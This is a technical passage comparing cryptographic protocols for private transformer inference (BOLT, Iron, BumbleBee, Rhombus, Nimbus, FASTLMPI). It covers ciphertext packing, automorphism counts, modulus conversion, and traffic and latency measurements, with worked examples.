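With 128 tokens there are 128 diagonals. The first needs one ciphertext multiplication and each of the others needs two. By this description, the server performs 255 such multiplications per head, or 3,060 for the 12 heads. The scores then go through softmax as additive shares.

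For the second attention product, the client packs its share of the attention weights by diagonals, encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server adds its own share under encryption, so it now holds both the full attention weights and the values V from the earlier step in encrypted form. If the attention weights are [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and V = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the main diagonal is (1, 4). The server extracts it with a mask and copies it for each column of V by rotating and adding, which gives (1, 4, 1, 4). Multiplying this by the columns of V, (5, 7, 6, 8), gives (5, 28, 6, 32). The other diagonal, (2, 3, 2, 3), times the rotated columns (7, 5, 8, 6) gives (14, 15, 16, 18). The sum is (19, 43, 22, 50), which contains the two columns of the product.

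The columns of V have the same rotation problem as those of K. For V, the server combines the masks for the rotated columns with the mask that extracts the diagonal, so it still needs only one masking step.

### Depth, precision and parameters

The queries and keys each result from one multiplication, and the server then multiplies them together. Masking before and after this second multiplication would bring the multiplicative depth to 4. Postponing the first mask reduces the depth to 3, which Pang and colleagues also give for the second attention product. Postponing the mask requires more multiplications and rotations, but each is faster because the ciphertexts are smaller.

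BOLT uses a 218-bit ciphertext modulus for these steps. This is near the security limit for N = 8,192, so a fourth multiplication would probably have required doubling N.

The attention products also need a larger plaintext modulus, about 29 bits instead of 19, because the server cannot truncate encrypted numbers. The layer's input has 5 fractional bits and the weights have 6, so the queries and keys have 11 each and the scores have 22. That leaves about 7 of the 29 bits for the sign and the whole-number part. If inputs and weights had 12 fractional bits, as in Iron, the scores would have 48 fractional bits. BOLT's encrypted attention products therefore depend on the fine-tuning that adapts the model to low precision.

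Encrypted multiplication is far slower with much larger parameters. Garimella and colleagues used an outer-product method with CKKS parameters that allow bootstrapping, where N is 65,536. Multiplying two encrypted matrices for GPT-2 with 64 tokens took between 67 and 172 seconds, depending on the size of the ciphertext modulus.

### Converting between moduli

After each encrypted product, BOLT has to convert the shares modulo the prime t to shares modulo 2^ℓ. Suppose t is 97, 2^ℓ is 256, and the parties hold 60 and 91 as shares of 54. The shares add up to 151, which equals 54 modulo 97 but stays 151 modulo 256. The parties have to subtract 97 if the sum is 97 or more, but neither can tell from its own share whether it is. They run a comparison protocol that gives them the answer as a shared bit, and then a selection protocol that gives them shares of either 97 or 0 to subtract.

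In the other direction, BOLT skips this step. The conversion then fails with probability |x|/2^ℓ, so skipping the step is safe only if the ring is wide enough. GELU uses 21-bit shares, and the next product takes inputs with 4 fractional bits, so the number 1 is stored as 16. At 21 bits, the conversion would fail about once in 131,000 entries, or three times among the 393,216 GELU outputs of a layer. BOLT therefore extends the shares to 37 bits first, which reduces the failure rate to about one in 8.6 billion.

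Pang and colleagues estimate that making this direction exact too would add 3 to 7 percent to the running time, on top of the 2 to 9 percent that the existing conversions take. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, BOLT scored 91.7 percent with all tokens and 92.8 percent when it discarded half of them. Pang and colleagues blame conversion errors for the lower score, but the evidence is weak. The unprotected model scored 92.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance could explain much of the difference.

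*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) reduces the number of conversions by merging neighbouring linear operations, so that they run under encryption without a return to shares in between. Its system, BLB, needs 21 times less communication than BOLT and, on graphics processors, has 13 times lower latency.

### Traffic in one layer

Pang and colleagues ran BERT-base with 128 tokens on two Amazon cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors, and used 32 threads. Iron's code was not public, so they reimplemented it from the paper. BOLT can discard the less important half of the tokens partway through the model, but the figures below are for runs that keep all of them. Pang and colleagues call the first encrypted step "Linear 1". It computes the queries, keys and values and then multiplies the queries by the keys.

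| Step in one layer | BOLT's ciphertexts (calculated) | BOLT (MB) | Iron, reimplemented (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 36 | 7.06 | 4,844 | 686 |
| Attention weights by values | 36 | 9.88 | 4,918 | 498 |
| Output projection | 24 | 4.51 | 47.65 | 10.6 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 60 | 9.01 | 95.40 | 10.6 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 60 | 13.52 | 95.21 | 7.0 |

The packing rule accounts for BOLT's figures. If each ciphertext from the client takes 0.25 MB and each reply 0.125 MB, the last three rows come to 4.5, 9.0 and 13.5 MB. The replies are smaller because the server reduces the ciphertext modulus before sending them, which is called modulus switching. The match suggests that the figures exclude the rotation keys, which the client has to supply beforehand, one for each rotation distance.

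The ratios for the last three rows reflect both better packing and modulus switching, which the reimplemented Iron does not seem to use. Iron's traffic corresponds to 192, 384 and 384 ciphertexts of about 0.25 MB each. If its replies were also half that size, the ratios would be about 8, 8 and 5.

The gap is smaller still by Iron's own measurements. Hao and colleagues report 15.45 MB for a product of the same shape as the output projection, which is 3.4 times BOLT's traffic. Part of the difference from 47.65 MB arises because Pang and colleagues chose larger encryption parameters for Iron to make room for noise flooding, a security measure.

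BOLT's matrix products require 44 MB of communication per layer, or about 0.5 GB for the model. This is less than 1 percent of the 59.6 GB that a whole inference sends. Almost all the rest comes from the non-linear functions and conversions.

### Running time on fast and slow networks

The table below gives times in seconds for all 12 layers. The fast network carries 3 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and the slow one carries 100 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

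| Step | Iron, fast | BOLT, fast | Iron, slow | BOLT, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 122.1 | 53.7 | 2,558 | 56 |
| Attention weights by values | 84.0 | 33.5 | 2,528 | 37 |
| Output projection | 6.9 | 4.8 | 33 | 7 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 21.2 | 21.7 | 92 | 27 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 21.0 | 18.1 | 92 | 22 |
| Whole inference | 475 | 185 | 12,759 | 2,855 |

For Linear 1, BOLT is 2.3 times as fast as the reimplemented Iron on the fast network and 45.7 times as fast on the slow one. BOLT's time hardly changes between the two networks because its matrix products are almost entirely computation. These products take 71 percent of the total running time on the fast network but 5 percent on the slow one, where communication slows the non-linear functions.

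On the fast network, the three products that involve only weights take about as long in BOLT as in Iron, and the widening product is slightly slower. Pang and colleagues also tested a link of 25 gigabits per second, where BOLT's linear layers ran at 0.98 to 1.44 times Iron's speed. They suggest a system that chooses its multiplication protocol according to the network.

In BOLT, multiplying attention weights by values takes 33.5 seconds for 12.6 million multiplications of single numbers per layer, while the widening feed-forward product takes 21.7 seconds for 302 million, so the attention product is about 37 times as slow per multiplication. If computing the queries, keys and values ran at the speed of the widening product, it would take about 16 of the 53.7 seconds in Linear 1, leaving about 37 for multiplying queries by keys. The two attention products would then take more than half of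 the time for all matrix products, although they contain only 2.7 percent of the multiplications.

### Did Iron encrypt its attention products?

The 686-fold and 498-fold reductions depend on how Iron multiplies two hidden matrices. Pang and colleagues say that Iron uses secret sharing for this, and their version of it does. That version takes 38 rounds of communication for Linear 1, compared with two for an encrypted product. They say they confirmed "the implementations and the performance" with Iron's authors, whom they also thank for explaining the original program.

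Iron's paper, by contrast, describes encrypted cross terms. If the cross terms are encrypted, the measurements by Hao and colleagues imply about 46 MB for the three weight products in Linear 1 and 42 MB for multiplying queries by keys. The total of 88 MB is 12.5 times BOLT's 7.06 MB, rather than 686 times. The same measurements imply 42 MB for multiplying attention weights by values, which is 4.2 times BOLT's figure.

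These estimates use Iron's smaller encryption parameters. With the parameters Pang and colleagues chose, the three weight products take 576 ciphertexts and the 24 cross terms take another 576, for a combined 288 MB. BOLT's advantage would then be about 41 times for Linear 1 and 15 times for multiplying attention weights by values.

Hao and colleagues measured 198 MB of traffic for all the matrix products in a layer, which is also consistent with encrypted attention products. Their figure of 13 percent for linear operations implies more traffic, but it includes truncation.

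In the reimplementation, Linear 1 and the second attention product together send 9,762 MB per layer, more than the published total for an entire Iron layer. The system that Hao and colleagues measured therefore cannot have used the reimplementation's method.

The discrepancy carries over to the totals. Pang and colleagues report 281 GB for a whole inference with Iron. Iron's published 6,532 MB per layer comes to 76.5 GB over twelve layers, which is the total Lu and colleagues use. With that total, BOLT sends 1.3 times less data than Iron instead of 4.7 times less. The attention products account for a little over half of the gap between the two totals, and the non-linear functions for much of the rest. For example, the reimplementation sends 7,960 MB per layer for GELU, compared with Iron's published 3,848 MB.

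Overall, however, the reimplementation took less time, finishing in 475 seconds on the fast network. At its published 168.4 seconds per layer, the original would have needed about 2,020 seconds on a network of almost the same speed, though on machines with fewer processors.

Encrypted cross terms might be faster than BOLT's method on a fast network. Multiplying attention weights by values would take an estimated 1.6 seconds per layer, based on Iron's measurements, while BOLT takes 2.8 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, sending Iron's 42 MB would add more than 3 seconds and make BOLT faster. The machines and encryption parameters differed, so only a direct test could show which method is faster.

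The traffic reported for the reimplementation is hard to explain. With 37-bit shares, the formula for oblivious transfer predicts about 2,330 MB for multiplying attention weights by values, less than half of the measured 4,918 MB. Sending the whole run's 281 GB in one direction at 100 megabits per second would take about 22,500 seconds, but the run took 12,759. Either the link carried traffic in both directions at once, or the count includes each message twice. BOLT's own total shows the same pattern, so double counting would not change the ratios between the two systems.

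It is unclear what the Iron team confirmed. They may have checked only parts of the reimplementation, or their own program may have differed from the paper in ways that the published measurements do not show.

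## Compressing the encrypted replies, as in BumbleBee

BOLT fills its ciphertexts, but its slots need a prime modulus, so the parties must convert their shares after each product. BumbleBee, which Lu and colleagues presented in February 2025, keeps Iron's coefficient packing and works modulo 2^ℓ. The server multiplies as in Iron, then merges many sparse replies into a few full ones before sending them.

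### Why the replies are sparse

In Iron's packing, when an m′ × n′ × k′ window fills the polynomial, only one in every n′ coefficients of the encrypted reply is useful. For a 16 × 768 input and 768 × 3072 weights, Lu and colleagues estimate that coefficient packing needs about 25 MB of traffic. The result has 49,152 entries, which would fit into six ciphertexts of 8,192 coefficients each. Filling the replies with useful coefficients reduces the traffic to about 2.9 MB.

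Leaving out the unused coefficients shrinks only c₀, the first of the two polynomials in a reply. The client needs all of c₁ to decrypt, because every coefficient of the product c₁s depends on every coefficient of c₁.

### Picking out entries one at a time

PackLWEs, a procedure published by Chen, Dai and colleagues in 2021, can collect chosen coefficients from many ciphertexts into one. The server first makes a separate ciphertext for each wanted entry. The entry becomes the first coefficient of a new polynomial whose other coefficients are random (*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, 2025). The server then clears the random coefficients and merges the ciphertexts.

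Clearing and merging use automorphisms, which replace X with X^g in the encrypted polynomial for some odd number g. Slot rotations are also automorphisms, so clearing and merging need the same key switch that makes rotations slow. Merging 8,192 entries into one ciphertext takes 8,191 automorphisms. A 128 × 768 result fills 12 ciphertexts, so packing it takes 98,292 automorphisms, while computing the product takes 9,216 multiplications by plaintext polynomials.

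### Cancelling the unwanted coefficients

BumbleBee clears the unwanted coefficients of a whole reply at once. Suppose N = 8, so X⁸ = −1, and only the coefficients of X⁰ and X⁴ are useful. If the server replaces X with X⁹, each power X^i becomes X^(9i) = X^(8i) · X^i, which is X^i for even i and −X^i for odd i. Adding the result to the original polynomial cancels the odd powers and doubles the even ones.

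The server then replaces X with X⁵ in the sum. This turns X² into X¹⁰ = −X² and X⁶ into X³⁰ = −X⁶, but leaves X⁴ unchanged, because X²⁰ = X⁴. Adding the result to the original sum cancels the X² and X⁶ terms. The table shows both steps for a polynomial whose useful entries are 7 and 9.

| Step | X⁰ | X¹ | X² | X³ | X⁴ | X⁵ | X⁶ | X⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
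| Copy with X⁹ for X | 7 | −3 | 5 | −2 | 9 | −4 | 1 | −6 |
| Sum | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy with X⁵ for X | 14 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 18 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two useful entries are now four times too large, so the server multiplies the ciphertext at the start by the inverse of 4 modulo q, the ciphertext modulus. This inverse exists because q is odd, even though 4 has no inverse modulo 2^ℓ.

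In general, r automorphisms clear all coefficients except every 2^r-th one. The useful entries are n′ positions apart, so n′ must be a power of two. The parties can choose the window to ensure this.

### Interleaving the cleaned polynomials

In the example, a cleaned polynomial uses two of its eight positions. The server can shift three more like it by one, two and three positions, then add all four to get one full ciphertext. Each shift is a multiplication by a power of X, which needs no key switch.

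This simple version takes two automorphisms for each of the four polynomials, or eight in total. Lu and colleagues reduce the number to three by cleaning polynomials in pairs. Let a and b be two polynomials in which only the even powers are useful, and let τ be the replacement of X with X^(N+1). Cleaning them separately and shifting b by one position gives

a + τ(a) + X(b + τ(b)).

Since τ changes the sign of odd powers, X·τ(b) equals −τ(Xb). The expression is therefore equal to

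a + Xb + τ(a − Xb),

which needs one automorphism instead of two. The server repeats this on the results until one polynomial is left. Starting with 64 polynomials, it needs 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 automorphisms.

These are the calculated numbers for a 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product, with N = 8,192 and n′ = 64.

| Packing method | Automorphisms per full reply | Automorphisms for 12 replies |
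|---|---|---|
| Entry by entry (PackLWEs) | 8,191 | 98,292 |
| Interleaving, simple version | 384 | 4,608 |
| Interleaving, in pairs | 63 | 756 |

Interleaving in pairs therefore needs 130 times fewer automorphisms than PackLWEs. On four threads, packing alone took 0.48 seconds for a 256 × 768 result, compared with 74.9 seconds for PackLWEs, making it 154 times faster. On 16 threads it was only 53 times faster, close to the factor of about 50 that Lu and colleagues give in their introduction. PackLWEs benefits more from extra threads because the last rounds of interleaving have only a few automorphisms to run in parallel. For large products, Lu and colleagues suggest running several interleavings at once, for example four with eight threads each.

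BumbleBee leaves the reply uncompressed when there is only one, and it uses PackLWEs instead of interleaving when the result has far fewer than N entries. When each attention head gives a small result, it combines the replies from several heads.

### Choosing the window

A larger n′ lets the client send fewer ciphertexts, but it leaves more sparse replies for the server to merge. Lu and colleagues choose the window that minimises

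P_C × (number of automorphisms) + P_B × (number of ciphertexts sent in both directions),

where P_C is the price of computing one automorphism and P_B is the price of sending one ciphertext. The table gives calculated values for the same 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product. The traffic assumes half-size ciphertexts from the client and full-size ones from the server.

| Window | Ciphertexts from client | Ciphertexts from server | Automorphisms | Traffic (MB) |
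|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 8 × 8 | 96 | 12 | 84 | 17.2 |
| 128 × 16 × 4 | 48 | 12 | 180 | 10.3 |
| 128 × 32 × 2 | 24 | 12 | 372 | 6.9 |
| 128 × 64 × 1 | 12 | 12 | 756 | 5.2 |

The last row is the better choice when the network is slow or the processor is fast, and a smaller n′ is better when the network is fast. Raising n′ above 64 adds automorphisms without reducing traffic, because both sides already send full ciphertexts. Lu and colleagues recommend setting n′ to about √N, or about 90 here.

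### Measurements of one product

Lu and colleagues timed the product with 64-bit shares and 25 threads per machine.

| Replies | Traffic (MB) | Time at 1 Gbit/s (s) | Time at 400 Mbit/s (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 30.16 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| Packed entry by entry | 5.02 | 7.07 | 7.85 |
| Interleaved | 5.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The measured 5.02 MB is close to the 5.2 MB calculated for the largest window. Compression reduces the number of ciphertexts by a factor of eight, from 192 to 24, but reduces the traffic only by a factor of six, because every coefficient in a full reply is needed and the server can no longer leave out most of c₀.

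Packing entry by entry reduces traffic as much as interleaving does, but it takes about 11 times as long as no compression at 1 gigabit per second and about 7 times as long at 400 megabits per second. Interleaving is slightly faster than no compression because its ciphertexts take less time to send. At 1 gigabit per second, sending takes about 0.25 seconds without compression and about 0.04 with interleaving. Subtracting these from the total times leaves 0.41 seconds of other work without compression and 0.47 with interleaving. On a much faster link, interleaving would therefore reduce traffic but probably not save time.

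For the embedding lookup of one GPT-2 token, BumbleBee used PackLWEs because the result has only 768 entries. Compression reduced the traffic from 20.84 to 1.38 MB, and the time at 1 gigabit per second barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46 seconds.

### The LLaMA-7B run

Lu and colleagues also ran LLaMA-7B on eight input tokens. Producing one output token took 7.96 minutes over a 1 gigabit per second connection and used 6.27 GB of traffic. LLaMA uses SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU.

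| Operation | Time (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projections (weight products) | 316.3 | 1,229 |
| Attention products | 11.8 | 803 |
| Embedding lookup | 6.8 | 47 |
| SiLU | 17.3 | 2,182 |
| Entry-by-entry products in softmax and normalisation | 16.6 | 1,924 |
| Other listed operations | 16.3 | 234 |
| Time not itemised | 92.5 | – |
| Total | 477.6 | 6,420 |

The linear projections took two thirds of the time. Their traffic takes only about ten seconds to send on this network, so nearly all of the 316 seconds was computation. After compression, the weight products are limited by the processor and no longer by the network.

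Lu and colleagues attribute about half of the traffic to activation functions. The exact share depends on how you divide the entry-by-entry products between softmax and normalisation. SiLU alone caused 34 percent of the traffic, slightly more than all the matrix products together.

The attention products contain about 0.03 percent of the multiplications in the matrix products but caused 39 percent of their traffic, probably because compression shrinks only the replies. Each of the 32 heads needs its own encrypted input for each of the two cross terms, and these 64 half-size ciphertexts make up about 9 MB of the average 12.5 MB for one attention product in one layer.

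In GPT-2 with 128 tokens, matrix products took 103 of 184 seconds, or 56 percent, which is below the 70 to 95 percent that Lu and colleagues state for matrix multiplication. The projections sent 0.46 GB. Without compression, they would have sent about 2.2 GB under Iron's packing rule, so interleaving saved about 1.7 GB in a run that used 6.6 GB in total.

BumbleBee improved considerably between its 2023 preprint and publication. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues reported about 14 minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, and their compression was only about 20 times as fast as PackLWEs.

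### The case for one modulus

Lu and colleagues argue that BumbleBee outperforms BOLT mainly because its matrix products and non-linear functions both work modulo 2^ℓ. To make one of its two conversions between moduli more efficient, BOLT needs a multiplication of shared numbers whose output has more bits than its inputs, which it performs with oblivious transfer (OT). BumbleBee multiplies shared numbers under homomorphic encryption. Earlier research cited by Lu and colleagues found that this takes five to six times less traffic than OT.

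Multiplying many pairs of numbers under encryption requires slots, and slots require a prime t. The shares are modulo 2^ℓ, so BumbleBee rescales between the two moduli. One party multiplies its number x by t/2^ℓ and rounds. The other party multiplies the result by its number y modulo t, and scaling back by 2^ℓ/t gives xy modulo 2^ℓ. This works if t is larger than 2^(2ℓ).

For example, to multiply 6 by 5 with 2^ℓ = 8 and t = 97, we first scale 6 to 6 × 97/8 = 72.75, which rounds to 73. Then 73 × 5 = 365, which is 74 modulo 97. Scaling back gives 74 × 8/97 ≈ 6.1, which rounds to 6. This matches the true product, 30, which is 6 modulo 8.

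With 64-bit shares, the rescaling allows a t of about 128 bits, while an earlier method needed about 168. For about a million pairs, the rescaling cut traffic from 140 to 106 MB and time from 2.39 to 1.71 seconds.

The main benefit of using one modulus is therefore in the non-linear functions. Converting between moduli takes only 2 to 9 percent of BOLT's running time. BumbleBee also has two advantages that do not depend on the modulus. It uses a form of OT with less traffic, and it evaluates polynomials with squares where possible, because squaring a shared number produces one cross term instead of the two in an ordinary multiplication. Lu and colleagues do not measure how much each of these contributes to the difference from BOLT.

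A single modulus also does not remove the overhead of converting between encryption and shares. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* finds that truncation and these conversions account for more than 80 percent of BumbleBee's traffic. The paper counts both sending the ciphertexts and adjusting the shares as part of conversion.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that BOLT's prime may let the server perform fewer automorphisms. For the 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product, BOLT needs 168 rotations, while interleaving needs 756 automorphisms.

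### Fewer automorphisms with Rhombus

*Rhombus* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that coefficient packing can match BOLT's count without a prime modulus. It merges ciphertexts in a way similar to interleaving in pairs, then uses the fact that the sparse replies are all products of different weights with the same encrypted inputs.

Let w be a polynomial of weights and c a ciphertext from the client. An automorphism τ satisfies τ(w·c) = τ(w)·τ(c), so the server can apply τ to c once and reuse the result for every w. The server must also apply τ to each w, but this needs no key switch because the weights are unencrypted.

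Each further round handled this way doubles the number of transformed copies of c, while each round of ordinary merging halves the number of ciphertexts left. He et al. therefore switch to ordinary merging halfway through. Merging 64 sparse replies takes six rounds. For the first three, the server makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 transformed copies of each input ciphertext. For the last three, it merges eight ciphertexts into one with 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 automorphisms. With 12 input ciphertexts and 12 replies, the total is 12 × 7 + 12 × 7 = 168 automorphisms.

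This is the same number as in BOLT, because the two stages play the same role as baby steps and giant steps. The drawback is extra noise, because Rhombus adds some of the automorphism noise before the multiplication, which then enlarges it, while interleaving adds that noise afterwards.

He et al. compared three methods for multiplying by the weight matrices of BERT-base with 128 tokens, using 37-bit shares and four threads. They tested each method on a fast network (3 gigabits per second) and a slow one (100 megabits per second).

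| Weight matrix | Method | Fast network (s) | Slow network (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 | Iron | 1.27 | 2.96 | 15.6 |
| 768 × 768 | BumbleBee (preprint) | 2.39 | 2.45 | 2.93 |
| 768 × 768 | Rhombus | 0.63 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 768 × 3072, widening | Iron | 4.86 | 7.67 | 31.3 |
| 768 × 3072, widening | BumbleBee (preprint) | 9.4 | 10 | 7.35 |
| 768 × 3072, widening | Rhombus | 2.07 | 2.55 | 6.75 |
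| 3072 × 768, narrowing | Iron | 5.26 | 8.52 | 31.3 |
| 3072 × 768, narrowing | BumbleBee (preprint) | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 3072 × 768, narrowing | Rhombus | 2.88 | 3.12 | 6.75 |

Rhombus was 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast as BumbleBee on the fast network for these three products, with slightly less traffic. But He and colleagues tested the 2023 preprint of BumbleBee. The number of automorphisms they report for it matches the simple version of interleaving, which needs 4,608 for the 768 × 768 matrix, while the published version needs 756. One automorphism takes about 1.3 milliseconds on one thread in Lu and colleagues' timings, so the published version would save about 1.2 of the 2.39 seconds on four threads. It would then take about as long as Iron on the fast network and about twice as long as Rhombus. This estimate is rough because the machines and encryption parameters differed.

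For complete inference, He and colleagues tested ResNet50, an image-recognition model, instead of a transformer. Using their matrix multiplication method in an existing system reduced the time from 58 to 42 seconds on the fast network and from 213 to 141 seconds on the slow one.

### Graphics processors and complex numbers

Lu and colleagues suggest specialised hardware as the next step for interleaving, citing research in which graphics processors sped up automorphisms by up to two orders of magnitude. More recent systems use these processors but also change the encryption scheme. BLB, from *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, uses CKKS, which can rescale encrypted numbers between multiplications. It halves BumbleBee's traffic and cuts latency by a factor of 1.8. BLB ran the encrypted operations on graphics processors to get that latency, so the hardware may account for part of the gain.

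*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also fits more into each reply, by placing one vector in the real parts of the CKKS slots and a second in the imaginary parts. Each slot can hold a complex number, but earlier conversions to shares used only the real part, so this halves the ciphertext to send. In tests on graphics processors with GPT-2 and two BERT models, Zhu and colleagues report on average 2.6 times less online communication than BumbleBee and 2.1 times lower latency. The online figure leaves out the work of preparing the Beaver triples that EncFormer uses for its non-linear functions, whereas BumbleBee has no separate offline phase and its published totals include all traffic.

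## Encrypting the weights in advance, as in Nimbus, and later mixed designs

BumbleBee compresses the server's replies, but the client must still encrypt and send its share of the input for every weight product. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes this message by reversing the roles. The server encrypts its weights once and sends them to the client before the first inference, and the client then multiplies them by its unencrypted share. Like the later designs in this section, Nimbus mostly moves work to an earlier phase or to the party that holds one of the matrices unencrypted, instead of removing it.

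### The messages in Nimbus

In Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee, the client holds the secret key for the matrix products. In Nimbus, the server holds it. The first step below happens once, and the others happen for every weight product:

1. The server writes each row of W into the first coefficients of a polynomial and leaves the other coefficients at zero. It encrypts these polynomials and sends them to the client, which stores them on disk.
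2. For each row of its share X₀, the client multiplies every encrypted weight row by the matching entry and adds up the results. This gives an encryption of one row of X₀W.
3. The client merges several such rows into one ciphertext, subtracts a random matrix R and sends the result to the server.
4. The server decrypts X₀W − R and adds its own term X₁W. The client keeps R as its share.

Suppose X₀ = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[5, 7], [6, 8]]. The server encrypts 5 + 7x and 6 + 8x. The client computes 1 × (5 + 7x) + 2 × (6 + 8x) = 17 + 23x for the first row and 39 + 53x for the second. It shifts the second result by two positions and adds it to the first, which gives 17 + 23x + 39x² + 53x³. The coefficients are the four entries of the product, with no gaps between them.

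Each product takes one online message instead of two. With the roles reversed, noise can now leak the client's data to the server. The noise in the client's message depends on X₀, and a server that recovered X₀ could add X₁ and read the input. The client therefore has to hide the noise before sending the message, and the security proof assumes that the encryption scheme does this.

### Packing by rows

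Iron's packing computes inner products, which leave the useful coefficients far apart. Nimbus computes outer products, in which each entry of the client's share scales a whole row of weights, so the results are next to each other. Iron could use a similar layout, but the client would have to send about 10,000 ciphertexts to multiply a 128 × 768 input by a 768 × 768 matrix. In Nimbus, the many ciphertexts hold weights, and the server sends them only once.

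Ten result rows of 768 entries fit into a polynomial with 8,192 coefficients, so the 128 rows need 13 ciphertexts. The client merges the rows by shifting coefficients, which needs no key switch. BumbleBee needs 756 automorphisms to compress its replies for the same product.

In Nimbus, the client has to process all 8,192 coefficients of every encrypted weight row, although only 768 contain weights. The matrix product takes 98,304 multiplications of a ciphertext by a single number, whereas Iron and BumbleBee use 9,216 multiplications of a ciphertext by a polynomial. In return, Nimbus avoids most of the transforms that the other two systems use to multiply polynomials quickly.

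### Setup size and online traffic

The table shows the traffic for one layer of BERT-base with 128 tokens. Li and colleagues reimplemented Iron and used BumbleBee's open-source code.

| Weight product | Encrypted weights, sent once (MB) | Nimbus, online (MB) | BumbleBee (MB) | Iron (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 180 | 10.35 | 14.47 | 74.64 |
| Output projection | 180 | 3.05 | 6.71 | 40.20 |
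| Feed-forward, widening | 180 | 15.52 | 18.35 | 84.46 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 720 | 3.05 | 15.71 | 78.37 |
| Total | 1,260 | 31.97 | 55.24 | 277.67 |

The setup sizes follow from the packing rule. Each ciphertext takes 240 kB and holds one row of weights, so a matrix with 768 rows takes 180 MB even if it is 3,072 columns wide. The narrowing matrix contains as many weights as the widening one but has 3,072 rows, so it takes four times as much space.

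In the online phase, Nimbus sends 58 percent as much data as BumbleBee for these products, although the figure given in the text of the paper is 65 percent. The gap would probably be smaller in a comparison with the published version of BumbleBee, for which Lu and colleagues report 5.02 MB for a product the size of the output projection.

The client has to download and store about 15 GB of encrypted weights for all 12 layers, which is 23 times the size of the same weights as 64-bit integers. The download takes about five minutes at 400 megabits per second. The client doesn't need to keep all the weights in memory, because it can load the next layer's from disk while it waits for the network. Loading 180 MB took 0.09 seconds.

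Larger models are harder for the client to store in encrypted form. The layers of LLaMA-7B have about 6.5 billion weights. Even if every ciphertext were full, each weight would take 30 bytes, so the client would need nearly 200 GB.

### Speed and the client's workload

Li and colleagues gave both parties 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. Nimbus computed the weight products 7.2 to 12.5 times as fast as BumbleBee at 3 gigabits per second, and 2.9 to 4.0 times as fast at 400 megabits per second. The speedup is larger on the faster network because Nimbus saves more computation than traffic. A whole layer ran 2.7 to 4.7 times as fast, partly because Nimbus also uses simpler polynomials and 32-bit shares for softmax and GELU. Nimbus uses BumbleBee's method for the attention products, since neither matrix is known in advance.

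The client in Nimbus spent 20 to 30 percent as long computing the weight products as it did in Iron, where it has to encrypt and decrypt many more ciphertexts. Compared with BumbleBee, it took 0.7 to 2.7 times as long for a whole layer and about five times as long for the narrowing product. The server does much less, because its only remaining work on encrypted data is decrypting the client's messages. This suits a company with many clients, but the clients need powerful machines.

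### How many inferences repay the setup

Li and colleagues estimate that Nimbus becomes faster than BumbleBee after about three inferences, including setup, and reaches its full speedup after about 40. It takes much longer to reduce total traffic. Counting only the weight products, Nimbus sends 23 MB less per layer in each inference, so it takes 54 inferences to make up for the 1,260 MB of setup per layer. Averaged over 40 inferences, the setup still adds 31.5 MB per layer to each one, about as much as the weight products require online.

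With softmax and GELU included, Nimbus saves 394 MB per layer, which offsets the 15 GB setup download after 3.2 inferences. But 94 percent of that saving comes from improvements to the non-linear functions, which a system could adopt without encrypted weights or the download.

Assuming many inferences is reasonable for a hospital that processes notes with the same model every day. It is less reasonable for someone who asks a few questions, or for a model that changes often, because the server has to resend every changed matrix. A client generating text also runs many inferences, since each new token requires another pass through the model. But with a single token as input, a whole Nimbus layer was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as BumbleBee's, even excluding setup.

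### FASTLMPI and the cost of avoiding rotations

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation*, also use outer products, but the client encrypts its input during the online phase. Their system, FASTLMPI, uses slot packing. For a weight product, it computes

XW = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where xⱼ is a column of X and wⱼ is the matching row of W. The client repeats each entry of xⱼ once per output column and encrypts the result. The server repeats wⱼ once per token, multiplies slot by slot and adds up the products.

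With the matrices from the Nimbus example, the client encrypts (1, 1, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 4, 4). The server multiplies them by (5, 7, 5, 7) and (6, 8, 6, 8), which gives (5, 7, 15, 21) and (12, 16, 24, 32). The sum is (17, 23, 39, 53). The server needs no rotations because the client has already put every number where it is needed.

For an attention product, the parties first convert the queries and keys to shares. As in Iron, each party then multiplies its own shares without encryption, and the parties use encryption only for the cross terms Q₀K₁ᵀ and Q₁K₀ᵀ.

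To multiply a 128 × 768 input by the 768 × 64 query weights of one head, the client sends 768 ciphertexts and receives one. Chen and colleagues measured 271 MB of communication for this, which matches 769 ciphertexts of 0.353 MB each. They compare the method with BOLT on three networks.

| Network | FASTLMPI (s) | BOLT (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | 0.32 | 12.70 |
| 400 Mbit/s, 10 ms delay | 6.09 | 13.02 |
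| 200 Mbit/s, 40 ms delay | 12.62 | 13.78 |

The BOLT and FASTLMPI columns seem to describe different tasks. Chen and colleagues list 7.06 MB of traffic for BOLT, which is Pang and colleagues' figure for all of Linear 1, the first encrypted step in a BOLT layer. FASTLMPI's figures cover only one of the 36 weight products in that step.

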